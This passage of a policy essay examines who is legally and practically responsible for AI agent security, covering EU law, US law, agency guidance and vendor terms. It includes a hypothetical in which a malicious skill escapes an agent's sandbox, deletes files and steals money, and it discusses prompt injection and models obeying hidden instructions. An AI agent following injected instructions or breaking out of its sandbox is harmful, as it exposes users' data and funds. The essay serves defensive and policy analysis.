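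A better arrangement would place the heavier duties on businesses that earn money from free code. A volunteer who wrote the code on weekends may not even know that a company sells an agent built on it. The company has customers and income, and it can test the code, pay for fixes or use a different component.

Well-funded developers don't always respond well to security reports. OX says it reported the flaw in LangFlow, which IBM owns, on 11 January 2026 and got a direct acknowledgement 66 days later, on 18 March. OpenClaw's maintainers had a fix for Ethiack's report in their main code within two days. These are only two cases, and the first rests on OX's account, but they suggest that paid developers may need a duty more than some volunteers do.

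Some open projects would probably close or move more slowly under any new duty. No one knows how many, and the number would depend on whether the duty was to follow a few known practices or to guarantee a result.

### Whether protection makes users careless

Another objection is that people take more risks when they feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the benefit. Later research was more encouraging. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for instance, found in 2003 that seat-belt laws saved lives, and found no significant sign that belts made drivers more reckless.

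The same could happen with agents, since Ruth may stop reading skills once she has a sandbox. She would still be safer than before if the sandbox prevents more harm than her reading did.

In the earlier example, where she caught 80% and the sandbox prevented 90%, her risk would return to its level without the sandbox only if she stopped checking and also installed about 40 skills instead of 20. That could happen, particularly if the software now seems safe enough to connect to her bank. But a sandbox can also limit what the extra skills can reach, and users who stayed careful would keep the full benefit of both precautions.

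The objection is stronger against compensation than against protection. If the developer refunded every loss, Ruth would have less reason to look at a payment before approving it. Insurers deal with this by making customers pay the first part of a claim. Likewise, when users bear all the losses, a developer has less reason to finish its sandbox or turn it on, and its carelessness affects everyone who uses the product.

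### When "shared responsibility" assigns a duty

Paz concluded from the calendar dispute that AI needs a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each part of a product. The phrase is common in cloud computing, where the provider typically secures its buildings and machines, and the customer secures the accounts and data it keeps there. The model works reasonably well when both sides know which tasks are theirs.

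The Frontier Model Forum applies the same idea to agents. It suggests that deployers, the companies that serve agents to users, can sandbox the agents, limit their access, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs. Model developers have to keep working on prompt injection, and users decide what to use an agent for and how much to trust it. The Forum also says that security guidance should match what each party directly controls, which is a sound rule for dividing the work.

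But much of the brief describes what people "can" do, so a deployer that does none of it hasn't broken any commitment. The brief defines companies that provide tools and harnesses but assigns them no tasks. MCP's toolkits appear to fall into this category, so the brief doesn't help with the question OX and Anthropic were arguing about.

The document gives deployers the job of sandboxing, but this doesn't settle the calendar dispute either, because it's unclear who the deployer is. Anthropic seems to be the deployer because it serves Claude Desktop to the public, but it could answer that the user deployed the local server by installing it. Both readings are plausible, so the sandboxing may go undone because each party expects the other to do it.

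Approval prompts can blur responsibility in the same way. According to OX's advisory, several coding assistants didn't receive a vulnerability listing because the user had to approve a change to the server list, even though the user might not know what the change contained. The Forum itself worries that some people click through prompts without reading them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". When Ruth approves a prompt, she should be responsible for what it clearly showed her but not for a command it left out.

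A useful division of responsibility would name one party for each task and say when the task passes to someone else. On the arguments above, it might look like this:

| Task | Who should do it | When it passes to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating extensions from private files and from each other | The agent's developer | To a user or employer who knowingly turns the isolation off |
| Keeping strangers from choosing which command runs | The author of the application that takes the input | To the toolkit's makers as well, if they provide no practical safe method |
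| Inspecting featured extensions and removing malicious ones | The registry | To an employer that installs extensions from elsewhere |
| Choosing which mail, files and accounts the agent can reach | The employer, or the user if there isn't one | To the developer, if the product offers no real choice |
| Confirming an unusual payment | The user | To the developer, if the prompt hides the amount or the recipient |

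One company may have several of these tasks. Anthropic trains Claude, makes the desktop program and runs the marketplace for its extensions, so for Claude Desktop it is responsible for the tasks in the first and third rows.

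## What law and official guidance ask of each party

European Union law already makes whoever sells the software responsible for several of these tasks. The Cyber Resilience Act sets out how companies must design and maintain connected products, and a new Product Liability Directive determines who must pay when a defective product does damage. The United States has no general equivalent, so American users depend mostly on contracts, state courts and voluntary standards. Neither EU law deals specifically with prompt injection or skills, so how they apply to agents will stay partly uncertain until regulators and courts decide cases.

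### The manufacturer's duties in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network and is supplied commercially in the EU. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the product under their own name, wherever they are based. The Act normally covers an agent that runs on the user's computer. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that software that people use only through a browser is not itself a product under the Act. However, a cloud service counts as part of a local product if the manufacturer is responsible for the service and the product needs it to work.

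The manufacturer has to assess the product's security risks and then meet a list of requirements wherever they apply. Four of them matter most for agents:

- The product must have secure default settings.
- It must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market.
- Where applicable, security updates must install automatically by default, with an easy way to turn this off or postpone an update.
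- The design must limit the ways in for an attacker and reduce the damage from an incident.

Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that installing updates quickly is one of the most important things users can do to protect themselves. They concluded that manufacturers should make updates automatic, especially in consumer products. They made exceptions for components and for professional networks where an automatic update could disrupt operations.

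The manufacturer must also fix vulnerabilities without delay for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Security updates must be free and, where technically feasible, separate from new features. Ruth could then accept a fix without also giving her agent new abilities.

The Act doesn't mention sandboxes as a security control, but a regulator could reasonably decide that an agent isn't secure by default if it reads mail from strangers and runs commands without a sandbox. The risk assessment has to cover reasonably foreseeable use, which includes how people are likely to behave. A company that knows its users approve almost every permission request would struggle to argue that it expected them to study each one.

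But a manufacturer need not meet a requirement that doesn't suit the nature of its product if it explains why in its documentation and deals with the risk by other means. The preamble's examples of other means are limiting the product to trusted environments and informing users about the risk. OpenClaw's premise that it serves "one trusted operator" is close to such a limit. If regulators accept such explanations too easily, manufacturers could still warn users about a risk instead of adding a control.

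Read literally, the Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could keep every agent that reads email off the market. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. That seems to include a model's tendency to obey hidden instructions, and no model reliably resists all such attacks. Regulators will more likely ask how well the manufacturer has limited what a manipulated agent can do. Either way, a manufacturer can't exclude an attack from the definition by choosing not to treat it as a flaw.

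### What applies now and what starts later

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | The Act's rules on the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | The new liability rules, for products marketed after this date |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Act, including secure defaults, vulnerability handling and automatic updates |

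In December 2026, therefore, the Act mainly requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A manufacturer that learns that criminals are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available or, for a severe incident, a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also tell affected users how they can protect themselves. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the official reporting website opened on the day the duty began.

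The duty covers products already on the market. But a flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger it, as Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* points out, so Ethiack's discovery of the OpenClaw flaw wouldn't have triggered it by itself.

The maximum fine for breaching the main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the article on fines applies later than the reporting duty, so manufacturers appear to have over a year in which they must report but can't be fined under the Act for failing to.

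Products put on the market before 11 December 2027 don't have to meet the design requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. A new feature can count as a substantial modification if it increases the security risk in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in the original risk assessment. Agents gain new abilities so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

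### Free software and registries

The Act doesn't cover people who publish open-source software without making money from it. It may cover them if they monetise the software, for instance by charging more than cost for support or by using it to sell other services. Donations don't make a project commercial if its authors don't intend to make a profit.

The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. From 11 December 2027, a steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps develop. The Act exempts stewards from fines.

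It isn't always clear who counts as a steward. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the Commission for not exempting organisations that give a project only incidental support. The Commission adopted the guidance in July 2026, and it isn't legally binding, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

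A company that builds a commercial product on free code is responsible for the security of the whole product. It has to check the components it uses, fix any vulnerabilities it finds in them and share its fixes with the maintainers.

In the dispute over the MCP toolkits, the result would be closer to Anthropic's position than to OX's. If the Linux Foundation counts as the toolkits' steward, it would need a security policy but wouldn't have to give them secure default settings. A company whose commercial application passed a stranger's command to a toolkit would have to fix the application. In the calendar dispute, by contrast, Anthropic is the manufacturer because it markets Claude Desktop under its own name. It would have to show that the product's default settings were secure, even though users choose which extensions to install.

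Registries have fewer duties. A site that only hosts software doesn't become responsible for it under the Act. A store that supplies software commercially can count as a distributor. Distributors must check that a product carries the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that it complies, and must stop supplying any product they have reason to believe doesn't comply. Neither duty requires the store to read the code. The Act defines software in terms of computer code, so a skill that consists only of written instructions may not be covered.

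### Compensation for defective software

The European Parliament and Council's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Products placed on the market on or before that date stay under the old rules.

Article 4 of the Directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The Directive therefore covers some browser-only agents that aren't products under the Cyber Resilience Act. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that puts such code into a paid product can be liable for defects in that code.

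Because liability is strict, injured people have to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore make a claim much easier to win.

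Manufacturers can normally avoid liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, provided that supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. If attackers find a new way out of an agent's sandbox two years after its release and the manufacturer never issues a fix, it can't escape liability by showing that the sandbox was good enough when it was sold.

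If the manufacturer supplies an update and the owner doesn't install it, the preamble treats the installation as outside the manufacturer's control. Under Article 13, a court can also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. The preamble's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented or limited the harm. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced just because a criminal exploited the defect.

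### A malicious skill and a skipped update

Suppose Ruth lives in Ireland and buys an agent for her own laptop. The agent first went on sale in January 2028, so both laws apply to it. She asks it to turn her recipes into PDF files, and it installs a malicious skill from its maker's registry. The skill escapes the agent's sandbox, deletes her family photographs and a copy of the plumbing firm's accounts, and uses her saved passwords to steal €3,000.

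The sandbox had a flaw from the beginning. The maker released a fix three weeks before the attack, but Ruth had turned off automatic updates. If the fix had been installed, the skill could have reached only her recipes.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker seems to have met its duty on updates, since they were automatic by default and Ruth could turn them off. A regulator would still ask whether the maker knew about the flaw when it launched the product and whether it had considered the risk from skills in its own registry. Once the maker was reasonably certain that criminals had exploited the flaw, it would have 24 hours to send the early warning. It would also have to alert users. If it had broken the Act, it could be fined, but Ruth wouldn't receive any of the money.

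Ruth would have to use the Directive to seek compensation. The maker might reply that a stranger wrote the skill. The Directive can make a manufacturer liable for a defective component it authorised, but merely making it technically possible to connect a component isn't enough. The maker seems to have done more than that by running the registry and building an agent that installs skills from it, though a court would have to decide. Ruth may not need this argument, because the flaw in the sandbox was the maker's own.

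The maker's better reply is that she skipped the update. Because the sandbox was already defective when she bought it, skipping the update wouldn't automatically defeat her claim, but it could reduce her compensation, possibly to nothing. The Directive sets no percentage. Much would depend on what the maker had told her. If it had repeatedly warned her about an urgent security fix, she would probably lose a large share, but if it had mentioned only "improvements", it would be harder to call her negligent. If the fix wouldn't have stopped this skill, skipping it wouldn't have contributed to the damage.

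Even a complete win might not bring her much:

| Ruth's loss | Compensation under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Deleted family photographs | Yes, for example the cost of recovering them, but she may have no financial loss if she has a free backup |
| Deleted accounts of the plumbing firm | No, because the firm used the data professionally |
| €3,000 taken from her bank account | Probably not, because this is a purely financial loss |
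| Loss of privacy from the copied passwords | Not by itself |
| A medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |

Her bank may have to refund the stolen money under separate payment rules. But the Directive mostly doesn't cover stolen money and exposed secrets, the losses people most associate with a hijacked agent, so it gives agent makers only a weak incentive to prevent them.

If the agent had gone on sale in January 2027, the Directive would have applied. The Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements would have applied only if the maker had substantially modified the agent after those requirements took effect. Without them, Ruth would have had fewer legal standards to cite when arguing that the sandbox was defective.

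A firm that lets an agent read its customers' mail can't leave security entirely to the agent's maker, because the firm has legal duties of its own. If the skill also exposed personal details the plumbing firm held about its customers, EU data protection law would require the firm to show that it had taken appropriate security measures. The firm would normally have to report the breach to the authorities within 72 hours, and customers could claim compensation, including for distress.

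### The United States

The United States has no general statute making software companies liable for insecure products, although the Biden administration called for one in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. Someone harmed by an agent has to rely on contract law or on state law about negligence and defective products. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies whose security practices are unfair or deceptive.

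American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed where they concerned the design of the chatbot app Character.AI. Someone who has lost only money would often have a harder time suing, because many state courts don't allow negligence or product-liability claims for purely financial losses.

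In April 2023 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, launched Secure by Design, a programme to persuade software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. In May 2024 it added a voluntary pledge, with goals such as fewer default passwords and more customers installing security patches. More than 300 companies signed it, but CISA can't penalise them for missing the goals.

The programme has since lost momentum. Two of its leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left CISA in April 2025. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a related government-wide requirement for federal software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices, though individual agencies can still ask for these attestations. CISA's principles remain useful, but it's unclear how much work the agency still puts into the programme.

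NIST, the federal standards institute, is still developing its approach to agents. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative covers security controls, agents' identities and how agents connect with one another, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists two requests for public comment, one on agent security, which closed on 9 March 2026, and one on how agents prove their identity and permissions, which closed on 2 April. Any resulting standards will be voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They could still matter in court, because a company that ignores a widely used standard may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

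### What cyber agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published the clearest official statement on prompt injection, and it addresses the people who build and defend these systems. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns developers that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so they shouldn't treat it like SQL injection, which parameterised queries largely solved. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports the advice that developers should treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority, and limit what it can do once tricked. This advice supports sandboxes and narrow permissions much more than it supports warnings to users.

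*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* is guidance for organisations that use agents. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance recommends building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes a passage that tells organisations to assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency.

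| Who the advice is for | What they should do | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Assume that outsiders can manipulate the model, and limit the damage it can then do | NCSC |
| Organisations using agents | Build in controls from the start, begin with low-risk tasks and make actions reversible | The joint guidance |
| Manufacturers selling in the EU | Make defaults secure and security updates automatic, as a legal duty from December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act |
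| Users in the EU | Install security updates quickly | Preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act |

Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* describes the joint guidance as aimed at important systems in government and critical infrastructure. Ruth's firm could still follow the advice to start with low-risk tasks, for instance by letting the assistant draft replies but not send them. Building its own controls would be much harder, so the firm depends on the developer having followed the NCSC's advice.

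### What vendors' terms move to the user

Vendors' terms often give users far more responsibility than this guidance does. OpenClaw's MIT licence, a standard licence for free software, provides the program "as is" and excludes its authors' liability for damage. Paid products have similar clauses. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made users responsible for all the actions Claude takes for them and included a warning that those actions might contain errors. OpenAI's standard terms limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A customer paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240. OpenAI has separate terms for European customers.

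Article 15 of the EU's Product Liability Directive prevents companies from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability under the directive. Other EU rules make unfair standard terms unenforceable against consumers.

A 2019 EU directive on digital content also divides responsibility for updates between the seller and the consumer. The seller must provide the security updates that the product needs and tell the consumer about them. If the consumer doesn't install one within a reasonable time, the seller isn't liable for a fault caused solely by the missing update, provided that the seller explained what could happen without it and poor installation instructions weren't to blame. Ruth would therefore be responsible for a fault caused by a missing update only if the seller had told her about the update and the risk of not installing it.

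Businesses have less protection. The plumbing firm can't claim under the Product Liability Directive or the EU's consumer contract rules, so its contract with the vendor matters much more. American courts enforce many limits on liability, although they can reject extremely one-sided terms and are more reluctant to enforce limits that cover physical injuries.

Terms of use generally bind only the people who accept them. If a thief uses Ruth's mailbox to send fake invoices to the firm's customers, those customers could try to sue the agent maker, whose terms they never accepted. But they would usually have to show that the maker owed them a duty of care, which is difficult when they have only lost money.
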